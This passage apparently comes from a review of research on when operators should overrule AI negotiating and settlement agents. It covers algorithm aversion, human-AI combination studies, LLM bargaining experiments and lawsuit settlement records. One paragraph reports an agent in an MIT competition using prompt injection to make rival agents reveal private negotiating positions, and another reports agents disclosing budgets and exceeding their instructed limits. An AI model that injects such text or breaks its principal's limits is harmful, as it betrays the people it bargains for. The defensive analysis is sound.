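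Agents may predict their own performance better with more information than with more reasoning. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that when agents predicted their scores on long, specialised tasks, describing the evaluation procedure to them sharply reduced their errors, while more reasoning made almost no difference. An operator should therefore tell the agent the rules on costs, the deadlines and what counts as a successful result before asking for a continuation value.

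Training on final outcomes can also improve calibration. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, it lowered a small model's ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing its success rate. This training requires many completed attempts, which are easy to simulate but slow to collect from real disputes.

Even a simple correction needs a reasonable number of cases. If an operator has 25 past claims that the agent rated at about the same level, and 40% of them succeeded, the standard error of that rate is about 10 percentage points. In the company's lawsuit, a 10-point difference changes the claim's expected value by 20,000, so the company could not tell from such a record whether to accept 60,000 for a claim worth 65,000 under the corrected forecast.

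## Experiments on people who overrule algorithms

A well-calibrated estimate helps only if the operator acts on it. Psychologists have studied when people follow algorithms, mostly with forecasting tasks that involve no offers. Because the correct answers to these tasks are known, researchers can measure how much worse people do when they trust their own judgment instead.

### Losing confidence after seeing errors

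The best-known experiments on algorithm aversion are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They used facts such as test scores and work experience to forecast how real students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. Participants received $10 for an hour-long session that included the experiment. They could also earn a bonus of $1 for each of ten final forecasts that came within five percentiles of the student's actual rank. Before making these forecasts, they chose whether the bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

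Before choosing, some people had practised on 15 students and learned how well they had done, some had seen the model's results, some had seen both, and some had seen neither. People who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who had not. The same happened in two online experiments, with 410 and 1,036 people, on ranking US states by number of airline passengers, and when 354 people chose between the model and another participant.

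Participants in every group would have done better with the model. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model beat the human. Even these participants chose the model less often than people who had never seen its results, although in the smaller airline experiment that difference could be due to chance.

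Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected it to place 30 of the 50 states exactly, but at its actual rate it would place six. However, participants who had seen both sets of forecasts underestimated how much better the model was than they were. They correctly put their own average error at 8.3 ranks, but they put the model's at 6.5 when it was 4.4. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

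Nearly all of a litigation agent's visible failures come after an offer is refused, because after a settlement there is no trial to show that the advice was wrong. Algorithm aversion could therefore make operators settle too often.

### A small power to adjust

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether letting people adjust a model's forecasts would make them more willing to use it. They asked 288 people to forecast students' percentiles on a mathematics test, for a bonus of up to $5, and told them that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles.

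The size of the allowance hardly affected how many people chose the model. In an online experiment with 816 people, 47% chose it when they could not change its forecasts, 71% when they could change them by up to ten or five percentiles, and 68% when they could change them by only two. People also used less than their full allowance, and those allowed ten percentiles moved the forecasts by five on average.

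The benefit came mainly from getting people to use the model at all. In the last experiment, participants chose a method after a first round of forecasts. Those who relied on themselves had an average error of 24.5 percentiles, compared with 20.3 for those who adjusted the model freely, 17.9 for those who could adjust it by up to ten percentiles, and 18.2 for those who used it unchanged. Because participants chose their own methods, the groups may have differed in other ways. But the researchers had assigned methods at random in the first round, and people who adjusted freely also did worse then than people who had to use the model unchanged.

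An operator could have a similar allowance. If the agent values the claim at 65,000 and the operator may move that figure by up to 5,000, the operator can change the decision only for offers between 60,000 and 70,000, where mistakes cost little. A 5,000 adjustment is too small for an operator who has just learned that the main witness will not testify. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study of supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments reduced forecasting errors but their small ones did not help. A limit therefore suits adjustments based on hunches better than those based on new facts.

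### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often trust an algorithm more than other people. In one experiment, 202 participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds, and could then revise their estimate. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards it:

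weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who revises an estimate from 143 to 153 pounds after seeing advice of 163 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. On average, participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they were told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they were told it came from people. The differences were similar when participants forecast the popularity of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive.

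These results conflict less with algorithm aversion than they seem to, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the 2015 experiments, too, people who had not seen the model's results either preferred the model or were about evenly divided.

Whether people choose the algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people. Some chose between the algorithm and another participant, and others chose between the algorithm and themselves. The table also includes results from the adjustment experiments, which used the same task with 1,040 people.

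| Experiment | Alternative to the algorithm | What participants knew or could do | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues | another participant | no record of its errors | 88% |
| Logg and colleagues | own forecast | no record of its errors | 66% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues | own forecasts | told its average error | 47% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues | own forecasts | told its average error, could adjust by up to five ranks | 75% |

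The difference between 66% and 47% comes from separate experiments with different payments and numbers of forecasts, so it is only weak evidence that hearing about a model's errors puts people off. Showing people how the human's and the AI's records compare may work better. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalysed a study of medical choices and found that people preferred a human only when the human and the AI had equally good records, and preferred the AI when they knew it was better. But *In Praise of Computation* reports that although information about an algorithm persuaded many people to choose it, many others were unmoved.

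Professional experience can make people less willing to take advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same advice to 70 national security professionals and 301 members of the public, on questions that included two geopolitical forecasts. The professionals gave less weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. Several of the factors that make people reject algorithms apply to a lawyer who has seen an agent lose cases and is comparing its estimate with their own.

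### Whether a person and an AI beat the better of the two

People also make the opposite mistake, over-reliance, when they follow an AI system's advice without checking it enough. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) measured the combined effect of both mistakes by analysing 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people using the AI. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

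The results use Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. A positive figure means that the combination did better.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, for choices from a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
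| The same, for creating content such as text or images | +0.19 |

The last figure could be due to chance. Accepting or refusing an offer is a choice from a fixed set. If the agent also forecasts better than the operator, having the operator review every recommendation will probably make the results worse on average.

One study in the analysis shows that the person's own ability matters. Its AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at recognising when to trust it.

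The loss of 0.23 is relative to using whichever of the person or the AI is better alone, and an operator may not know which that is. A company that had used only people to check hotel reviews would have gained 14 percentage points by giving them the AI, but 18 by using the AI alone. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular agent and operator.

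The AI systems in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier. Better systems probably outperform people more often, and combinations of people and AI did worst when the AI was the stronger of the two.

Dividing the work between the person and the AI might avoid some of the loss. Only three of the experiments assigned them separate parts of a task in advance. The average result in those three was +0.22, but with so few experiments this could easily be chance. Decisions about offers can be divided this way, with the agent estimating the continuation value and the operator supplying new facts and the principal's aims.

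### Belief in the AI and confidence in oneself

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examines how people decide whether to rely on an AI system. In the experiment, 240 US adults did ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures, in varying order. A simulated AI assistant gave prepared answers that were right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in their own ability.

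A statistical model of these choices gives the effect of each rating while holding the other constant:

log-odds of delegating = constant + 1.92 × belief in the AI − 1.54 × confidence in oneself

Both ratings are fractions, so 70 out of 100 is 0.7, and the full model also adjusts for the task and the round. The odds of delegating rise by about 21% for every ten-point increase in belief in the AI and fall by about 14% for every ten-point increase in self-confidence. Biswas and colleagues consider belief in the AI the stronger influence, but the standard errors of 0.32 and 0.34 are probably too large to establish that the two effects differ in strength.

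The coefficient for belief was 1.82 when the researchers left self-confidence out of the model, and the coefficient for self-confidence was −1.12 when they left out belief. Both effects look stronger in the joint model, probably because people who rated the AI highly also tended to rate themselves highly. An operator's self-confidence is therefore of little use for predicting deference unless one also knows what the operator thinks of the agent.

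The coefficients also imply that people respond only weakly to their own ratings. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of delegating when they rate both the AI's accuracy and their own at 50%. If they instead believe that the AI is right 70% of the time and that they are right only 30% of the time, the formula gives a 67% chance that they delegate. With the ratings reversed, the chance is 33%. Someone who cared only about being right would always delegate in the first case and never in the second. The formula describes an average over many people, so some individuals may be more consistent.

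Participants were also slow to learn how good the AI was. The researchers asked them in advance what they would believe after one right or wrong answer, and used the replies to estimate how firmly they held their initial beliefs. On average, participants then changed their beliefs only 52% as much as Bayes' rule requires.

Operators who learn too slowly can rely on an agent too much. Suppose an operator believes an agent is right 80% of the time and gives that belief the weight of ten past cases. The agent is then right in only three of the next ten. Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to 55%, but an operator who adjusts half as much still estimates about 68%. If the operator's own judgment is right 60% of the time, they will keep deferring when they should stop.

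This seems to contradict the finding that people quickly abandon a model that makes mistakes. People's initial expectations may explain the difference. In the 2015 airline experiment, people expected far more of the model than it could deliver, so even someone who learned slowly would have lost much of their confidence in it.

Trust can also carry over from one task to another. Participants whose belief was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with a belief about three points higher. Much of this may reflect general optimism about AI, because the link almost disappeared when the researchers compared each person only with themselves. The varied task order gives better evidence. Participants' starting belief was about five points higher after a task in which the AI had been right 90% of the time than after one in which it had been right 30% of the time. An agent that buys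 packaging well might therefore get slightly more trust than it deserves when it handles a lawsuit.

### Showing the AI's confidence

A displayed confidence figure could help an operator decide when to defer. Suppose an operator is right 60% of the time and an agent 73%. Suppose also that the agent can separate the half of cases where it is right 95% of the time from the half where it is right only 51% of the time. The operator would be right about 78% of the time overall by following the agent only in the first half. A constant confidence figure of 73%, like Agent A's forecasts, would not help the operator choose which cases to defer on.

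Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, human-AI combinations did not perform significantly better or worse when people saw the AI's confidence or when they saw its explanations. They compared different experiments and did not separate calibrated confidence figures from uncalibrated ones, so their finding leaves open whether a reliable figure would help.

The results on delegation suggest that any effect could be small. If a displayed figure raised someone's belief in the AI by 20 points, the formula implies that a person who would have delegated half the time would instead delegate 59% of the time. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's theorem also shows that a figure calibrated across all cases can still mislead an operator who has information of their own.

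It also matters which probability the operator sees. In the company's lawsuit, a 40% chance of winning makes the claim worth 65,000, which supports refusing the offer of 60,000, but an operator who sees the 40% may take it as a reason to settle. If the standard deviation of the agent's estimate is 10,000 and its errors follow a normal curve, there is a 69% chance that the claim is worth more than the offer. The 69% is closer to what participants saw in these experiments, because it is the probability that the recommendation is right.

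### Differences between forecasting and answering an offer

No opponent can exploit the way people make these forecasts. The number of airline passengers in a state does not depend on whether anyone trusts the model. But if a contractor knows that a company has just gone to trial on its agent's advice and lost, the contractor may offer less, expecting the operator to settle. Bargaining experiments in which people choose between an AI adviser and an AI delegate are closer to that situation.

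The participants also made many decisions with little at stake. Bonuses in the aversion experiments were at most $10, and one poor forecast cost a dollar or less. A company deciding whether to settle may have only one lawsuit, and it cannot take back a settlement. Larger stakes might lead an operator to check the agent's work more carefully, or to keep their own opinion because they will have to answer for the result. Records of judges and managers who overruled recommendations are better evidence of what people do when more is at stake.

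Participants in the aversion experiments also had almost no good reason to reject the model, because they had the same facts as the model and their only aim was accuracy. An operator who settles because the company must pay wages next month is not making the mistake that these experiments measured. A high rate of overrides is therefore weak evidence of algorithm aversion unless the operators' reasons are known.

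## Experiments and trials with AI agents that bargain for people

Researchers have tested AI agents that bargain in trading games, simulated sales and a real office market. Only *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) let people overrule an agent's advice while they bargained. The other studies compared agents with people or with one another, though some of them recorded agents making mistakes that would have justified an override.

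### Adviser, coach and delegate

The 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours, so two players could both gain by swapping. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined in private. If both accepted, the software picked one at random. Each player's bonus was the average amount they gained over three games.

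In each game, the group had a different form of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- The *adviser* recommended a proposal or an answer, which the player could use, change or ignore.
- The *coach* commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- The *delegate* made the move itself, and the player could not stop or change it.

Players decided on every turn whether to use the help, and nobody else could see their choice. Afterwards, 44% said they would choose the adviser if they played again, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% none.

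Players had earned most in games with the delegate, where trades were worth about $4.64 per player, compared with $4.32 in coach games and $3.92 in adviser games. The researchers also compared each mode with groups that played without AI help in an earlier study, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). They calculated that those earlier groups achieved 53.7% of the largest possible total gain from trading. Groups with the delegate scored 8.4 percentage points more, groups with the coach 2.6 more and groups with the adviser 0.6 more. The evidence that the delegate caused the gain is weak, because a difference that large would still arise about 3% of the time if the delegate had no effect, or 10% after allowing for the three comparisons.

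The comparison with the earlier study has other problems. *Choose Your Agent* describes the pay as identical, but the earlier participants received a base payment of $4, not $10. It also says that the 53.7% comes from all 72 earlier groups. Those groups averaged about 58% over three versions of the game, and only the 24 that played the hardest version averaged 54%. The baseline is therefore either less certain than it appears, because it comes from only 24 groups, or too low, because it should be the average for all 72.

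Zhu, Thain and colleagues attribute participants' preference for the adviser to algorithm aversion. But the instructions did not mention that the agent tended to do better than people, so participants had little reason to trust it with the whole decision.

### How often people overruled the advice

Players used the AI for about half of their proposals, but for only 26–29% of their answers to other players' proposals. When the adviser drafted a proposal, they submitted it unchanged 71% of the time. When they changed one, they made the trade smaller more often than larger. They followed the adviser's draft proposals more often than its recommendations to accept or decline.

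The coach had less effect. Players revised 31% of their drafts after reading its comments and kept their first answer to another player's proposal 96% of the time. It is unclear whether the 96% covers all answers or only those where the coach disagreed.

In the delegate mode, players could refuse to delegate a turn, but once they had delegated it, they could not reject the agent's decision. This mode therefore provides no evidence about whether a person who sees an agent's decision should let it stand.

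### Whether the delegate improved everyone's offers

Zhu, Thain and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to two effects of its proposals: they reached the other players intact, and they improved the offers that people made by hand. Players in adviser and coach games weakened the AI's good proposals by changing or ignoring them.

The paper's figures allow a test of this explanation. In the table, the joint gain is the two traders' combined gain, and the last column counts a declined proposal as zero.

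| Mode | Proposal | Accepted | Joint gain per accepted trade | Joint gain per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | with AI | 40% | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Adviser | by hand | 50% | $2.68 | $1.33 |
| Coach | with AI | 53% | $2.90 | $1.53 |
| Coach | by hand | 50% | $2.75 | $1.36 |
| Delegate | with AI | 46% | $3.29 | $1.51 |
| Delegate | by hand | 51% | $3.11 | $1.58 |

The paper says the acceptance rates show how often players accepted other people's offers, but its counts fit only the proposals that players made with and without AI. If the rates describe those proposals, the AI's proposals created more value when accepted, but people accepted them less often in the adviser and delegate games. Averaged over all proposals, including rejected ones, they created slightly less value than proposals made by hand.

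The table also casts doubt on the first step of the explanation. Almost as many accepted trades began with the adviser as with the delegate, and they were nearly as valuable. Trades that people proposed by hand account for almost 90% of the difference in total gains between delegate and adviser games. The explanation therefore works only if the delegate's offers led people to make better offers themselves, and it is hard to see why similarly good offers in adviser games did not do the same.

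Players who never used the delegate for a proposal gained 21.6% more than players in the earlier study, which is tentative support for the second step. These players chose not to delegate, and better bargainers may have been more likely to make that choice, a possibility noted in the paper. The difference could also be due to chance. Players did not gain detectably more when the others in their group used the AI more often.

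The delegate's advantage may have other causes. The AI took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left people less time to think in adviser and coach games. Players also had to decide whether to delegate before they saw the AI's proposal, so they may have kept the turns on which they had already spotted a good trade. That would explain why delegate groups, which handed over only about half of their proposals, scored 62% while all-agent groups scored 59.5%. If so, the gain came from people choosing well when to defer. The experiment did not test this, and the difference in scores is small enough to be chance.

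### People, language models and Bayesian agents in the same game

Qian and colleagues, a team led from Google DeepMind, had 216 people play the game in groups of three. They then gave the same starting chips and values to groups of AI agents. People and agents played in separate groups, so no person bargained with an agent or received advice from one.

One kind of agent, a program written for this game, listed the values that the other players might place on their chips and struck out those that conflicted with the trades they accepted or declined. It then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, allowing for the chance that the others would decline. With three colours of chip, these *Bayesian agents* achieved 80% of the possible gain, compared with 62% for GPT-4o, 59% for people and 42% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. With four colours, GPT-4o and people both achieved 54%.

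GPT-4o and people reached similar totals in different ways. In accepted three-colour trades, a person who made the proposal gained $1.21 on average, while a GPT-4o agent gained $0.44. GPT-4o's successful proposals typically gave away more chips than they asked for, and other GPT-4o agents readily accepted them. This generosity does not reduce the group's total, which counts both players' gains equally. But a principal receives only one side's gain, so the same generosity could be expensive against a tougher opponent. The group scores therefore do not show which agent a principal should follow.

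GPT-4o also often traded early and then lacked the chips for a better trade later. Its instructions included the immediate change in wealth from each trade, which may have encouraged it to neglect the value of saving chips for later trades. The Bayesian agents did best overall even though they also accepted any trade with an immediate gain, so this habit did not always do much harm. In a lawsuit or purchase that ends once an offer is accepted, the operator should still ask an agent that recommends an early offer what it expects from later ones.

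### The Osaka bargaining experiment

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 people divide 100 points with another person or with GPT-5.4. The first player made an offer, the second could refuse and make a counteroffer, and the first could then make a final offer. Delay reduced what both players received, so if they agreed on the counteroffer, the first player kept only 60% of their agreed share and the second only 40% of theirs.

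People opened with an average offer of 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to the AI. They accepted offers of less than half about equally often from a person (85%) and from the AI (86%). An operator who predicts an agent's results from those of human negotiators may therefore expect slightly too much, at least if the other side knows it is dealing with an AI.

In a third version of the game, the AI's earnings could determine another participant's pay, and people accepted 98% of its low offers. Games in which nobody benefits from the AI's earnings may therefore understate how well an agent would do for a real principal. However, the instructions told participants only that their own pay might depend on an AI agent's earnings, so some may have accepted low offers for their own benefit.

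In the experiment, GPT-5.4 also made a mistake that an operator could catch. It refused 41 opening offers from people, and in 40 of those cases its counteroffer would have left it worse off than the offer it refused. On average it asked for about 41 points, which were worth less than 17 after the delay. People did the same in 29 of their 33 refusals in the first two versions. Economists usually interpret such refusals by people as a way to punish unfairness, but a principal may not want to accept a worse outcome for that purpose.

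An operator whose agent recommends refusing an offer can ask what counteroffer it plans to make. If the principal would be worse off with that counteroffer accepted than with the current offer, the operator should usually take the current offer. An exception is a long relationship in which refusing a low offer may bring better ones later.

### Overspending, early acceptance and deadlock

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had language models negotiate with each other over the prices of electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its user's budget, and the seller's agent knew the retail price and the wholesale cost. Both had instructions to refuse any deal that broke their limit. The researchers tested five budgets for each product, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

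| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

Agents overspent only under the three budgets below the retail price, at rates of about 20% for Qwen2.5-7B and nearly 5% for o3. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives the example of an agent with a $500 budget that bought an iPhone for $900. An operator can decide to overrule such a deal by comparing the price with the budget, without forecasting the continuation value.

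An agent can also stay within its budget and still get a poor price. When the budget was at or above the retail price, agents tended to accept as soon as the seller's price came within it. Across the nine models, the average discount was nearly nine percentage points larger with the budget that produced the best prices than with the one that produced the worst. Part of that difference is automatic, because a low budget rules out expensive deals.

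With the highest budget, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and both Qwen models sometimes paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller asked for the buyer's budget and the agent revealed it. A budget is only what the user can afford. If a company can get packaging elsewhere for 51 a case, it should overrule an agent that has a budget of 60 and recommends accepting 58.

Some agents kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum, until they reached the limit of 30 rounds. These deadlocks were most common among weaker buyers with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. In a deadlock, the operator should end the negotiation unless there is reason to think the seller's stated minimum is a bluff.

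These nine models are now old. In the study, the models that negotiated better tended to make fewer of these mistakes (a correlation of −0.67), so current models probably make fewer too. A small, cheap model may still make them.

Weaker agents also cost their users money without breaking any limit. When buying from DeepSeek-R1, GPT-3.5 and the Qwen models paid 1–2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did, and when selling to it, they earned 7–14% less.

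### Project Deal

A user may not notice that a weaker agent is getting worse prices. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market the company ran among 69 employees at its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic wrote each agent's instructions from the answers.

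After that, nobody could veto a deal or change the instructions. Anthropic says it does not think people should use agents this way in the real world. The employees had joined on the understanding that the exchanges would take place, so the experiment did not test whether an agent's deal is binding.

Each agent had $100 to spend. Together they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. One man's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. He had information the agent lacked that would have justified overriding the purchase, but he had no chance to do so.

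Anthropic also ran three simulated copies of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. In one run, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and in another, Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

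Participants then ranked their results from the different markets without knowing which model had produced them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results. Their average fairness ratings for the two models' deals were almost identical (4.05 and 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides).

Anthropic concludes that people did not notice the disadvantage. There are too few rankings to establish that on their own, because they are consistent with between about 40% and 78% of people preferring the Opus results. Even so, an operator should not rely on satisfaction to judge whether an agent deserves deference. Comparing the agent's prices with those another agent gets for the same items is a better test.

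Telling the agent to bargain hard did not detectably help either. Sellers who did so received about $6 more per item, but almost all of that was because they had set higher asking prices.

### Procurement agents in commercial use

Companies already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), an article from the payments news site PYMNTS, names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as examples. Fu and colleagues also cite a 2022 article on Walmart's chatbots, which negotiate prices and terms. These reports show that the agents are in use, but not how often staff overrule them or whether doing so improves the deals.

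According to PYMNTS, the agents handle more supplier deals than any human team could. Without them, many small contracts might therefore not be negotiated at all. Even a mediocre agent could then be worth using, and checking every deal by hand would remove much of the benefit.

Fu and colleagues describe a study of supply-chain bargaining by Chen and Huang in which people acted as retailers and language models as suppliers. Most results resembled those of bargaining between people, but the models obtained higher wholesale prices when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. Because the models were selling, the study does not show whether a company should defer to an agent that buys for it.

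PYMNTS also reports on an MIT competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One successful agent used *prompt injection*, meaning text written to make another model depart from its instructions, to trick its opponents into revealing their private negotiating positions. A supplier that did this to a company's purchasing agent could offer a price just inside the company's limit, and the agent would recommend accepting it. An operator who sees a final price very close to the limit should therefore read the conversation before agreeing.

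### Which studies measured overrides

| Study | Could a person overrule the agent? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, Thain and colleagues | yes, with the adviser and coach | changes to the AI's advice, and gains in each mode |
| Qian and colleagues | no | people and agents playing separately |
| Fu and colleagues | no | people bargaining against an agent |
| Zhu, Sun and colleagues | no | agents bargaining with each other |
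| Anthropic | no | deals, prices and satisfaction |

Even *Choose Your Agent* does not report whether players gained or lost by overruling the adviser's recommendation to accept or decline a trade. Its usage rates imply that the adviser made about 415 such recommendations and that players rejected more than 120. The researchers know what every chip was worth to each player, so they could calculate how much the player gained or lost at the time of each rejection. The effect on later trades would be harder to estimate.

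## Records of refused settlements and overruled recommendations

When settlement talks fail and a lawsuit goes to trial, the plaintiff has refused the defendant's last offer and the defendant has refused the plaintiff's last demand. Researchers can compare both figures with the eventual award. Their studies did not involve AI agents, but they show how people fare when they answer offers using their own judgment instead of deferring to an agent. Other field studies cover judges and retail managers who could overrule an algorithm, but their decisions were not about offers.

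### The last offer and the award

Kiser and colleagues examined 2,054 California civil cases that ended in a trial or arbitration and were reported between November 2002 and December 2005. About a fifth of the state's litigation lawyers worked on these cases. The data came from a publication that collects case reports from lawyers and tries to confirm each one with every side. Kiser and colleagues counted a decision error when the award was no better for a side than the last proposal it had refused.

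| | Share of cases | Average offer | Average demand | Average award | Average cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff erred | 61.2% | $48,700 | $565,800 | $5,700 | $43,100 |
| Defendant erred | 24.3% | $222,400 | $770,900 | $1,910,900 | $1,140,000 |
| Neither erred | 14.5% | $191,300 | $918,600 | $467,800 | – |

Three earlier studies that Kiser and colleagues review found similar error rates, 56–65% for plaintiffs and 23–26% for defendants.

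The 61.2% figure probably overstates how often plaintiffs turned down a better deal. The researchers recorded an offer of $0 when the defendant offered nothing, and they counted an award equal to the offer as an error. A plaintiff who received no offer and then lost at trial therefore counts as having erred. The published tables do not separate these cases.

The comparison also leaves out each side's own legal fees, which hides some errors. A plaintiff who refused 60,000, spent 15,000 on the trial and won 70,000 did not err by this definition but ended up 5,000 worse off than if they had accepted the offer.

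### Frequent small losses and rare large ones

Plaintiffs erred two and a half times as often as defendants, but the average error cost a defendant 26 times as much as it cost a plaintiff. Averaged over all the cases, plaintiffs' errors cost about $26,000 and defendants' errors about $277,000.

Those totals count only the refusals that went badly, but the average result of all refusals can be calculated from the table. Across all the cases, the average award was about $536,000, the average last offer $112,000 and the average last demand $667,000. Before legal costs, plaintiffs therefore received about $424,000 more on average than if they had accepted the last offer, and defendants paid about $131,000 less than if they had met the last demand. Even so, most plaintiffs would have done at least as well by accepting.

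Medical malpractice is the clearest example. Plaintiffs erred in 81% of those cases, the highest rate of any category, yet the average award was $235,000 and the average offer only $31,000.

A few very large awards probably account for much of these averages. A plaintiff with one claim and little money may reasonably prefer a modest settlement, while an insurer with thousands of cases can base its decisions on the average. Agreeing on a figure between the offer and the demand would have saved the cost of a trial, and failing to do so may have been the more expensive mistake for both sides.

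An operator therefore cannot judge an agent by counting how often a refusal turned out badly.

### What went with the errors

The type of case predicted errors better than the lawyers' experience, firm size or law school did. Plaintiffs erred in 64% of jury trials but 29% of arbitrations, while defendants erred in 22% of jury trials and 45% of arbitrations. An operator should therefore check whether the agent's record comes from the kind of tribunal that will hear the claim.

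Formal offers were another strong predictor of error. Under Section 998 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, a party who refuses a formal offer and then does worse at trial may have to pay some of the other side's costs. When only the defendant had made such an offer, plaintiffs erred in 83% of cases, compared with 61% when neither side had made one. When only the plaintiff had made one, defendants erred in 46% of cases, compared with 22% when neither side had.

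Kiser and colleagues suggest that the threat of a penalty may encourage the recipient to gamble, and that a side preparing a formal offer may evaluate its case more carefully. If the second explanation is right, a formal offer contains information about the claim, so an operator who receives one has good reason to ask the agent for a new estimate.

Some refusals that look like errors may reflect a different aim. Jeff Trueman, a mediator, points out that some lawyers define success in non-economic terms and would try the same cases again. However, when Gross and Syverud interviewed 735 lawyers for one of the earlier studies, only three said a case had gone to trial because of a desire for vindication. A lawyer's willingness to try a case again also does not show that the client would want to.

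### Lawyers' forecasts of their own cases

Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, measured the forecasts behind such decisions. They asked 481 lawyers in 44 US states to choose a case they expected to go to trial, state the minimum result they would count as a win, and estimate their chance of achieving it. The researchers telephoned the lawyers after the case ended.

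On average, the lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance of achieving their goal, and 57% did. Lawyers for civil plaintiffs were more overconfident. They forecast 65% on average, and 52% succeeded. Lawyers for civil defendants also forecast 65%, and 63% succeeded.

The lawyers' errors were larger at both ends of the scale than the averages show. Lawyers who put their chances at 45% or less gave an average estimate of 27% but succeeded 48% of the time. Those who were at least 86% confident succeeded only 70% of the time, according to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*.

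Errors like these could change the decision on an offer. If a lawyer gave the company's claim a 27% chance of winning, the claim would appear to be worth 39,000 and the 60,000 offer would look generous. At 48%, the claim would be worth 81,000. The study is only a rough guide to trial forecasts, though, because 59% of the cases settled and lawyers could meet their goals by settling.

Lawyers' calibration did not vary with years in practice. Listing reasons they might fail before giving a forecast made no difference either, and the lawyers who did this and those who did not both gave an average forecast of 64.3%. A similar instruction made one AI model's forecasts of software fixes more accurate, but the lawyers' result is a reason to test the instruction on legal claims before relying on it.

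Lawyers also remembered their results too favourably. In the follow-up interviews, 66% said they had achieved their minimum goal, but 57% had met the goal they originally stated. Of those who fell short, two thirds were pleased with the outcome. So an operator's memory of having beaten the agent's estimate is weak evidence unless the operator wrote down both forecasts at the time.

Spamann (2024) notes that such surveys cannot show whether working for a client causes the bias, because lawyers choose which side to represent. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning sides at random. In those Spamann describes, students still tended to overestimate the strength of their side's case, and negotiations broke down as a result. An operator who has spent months arguing the company's case may have the same bias, and should be cautious about overriding an agent because it seems too pessimistic.

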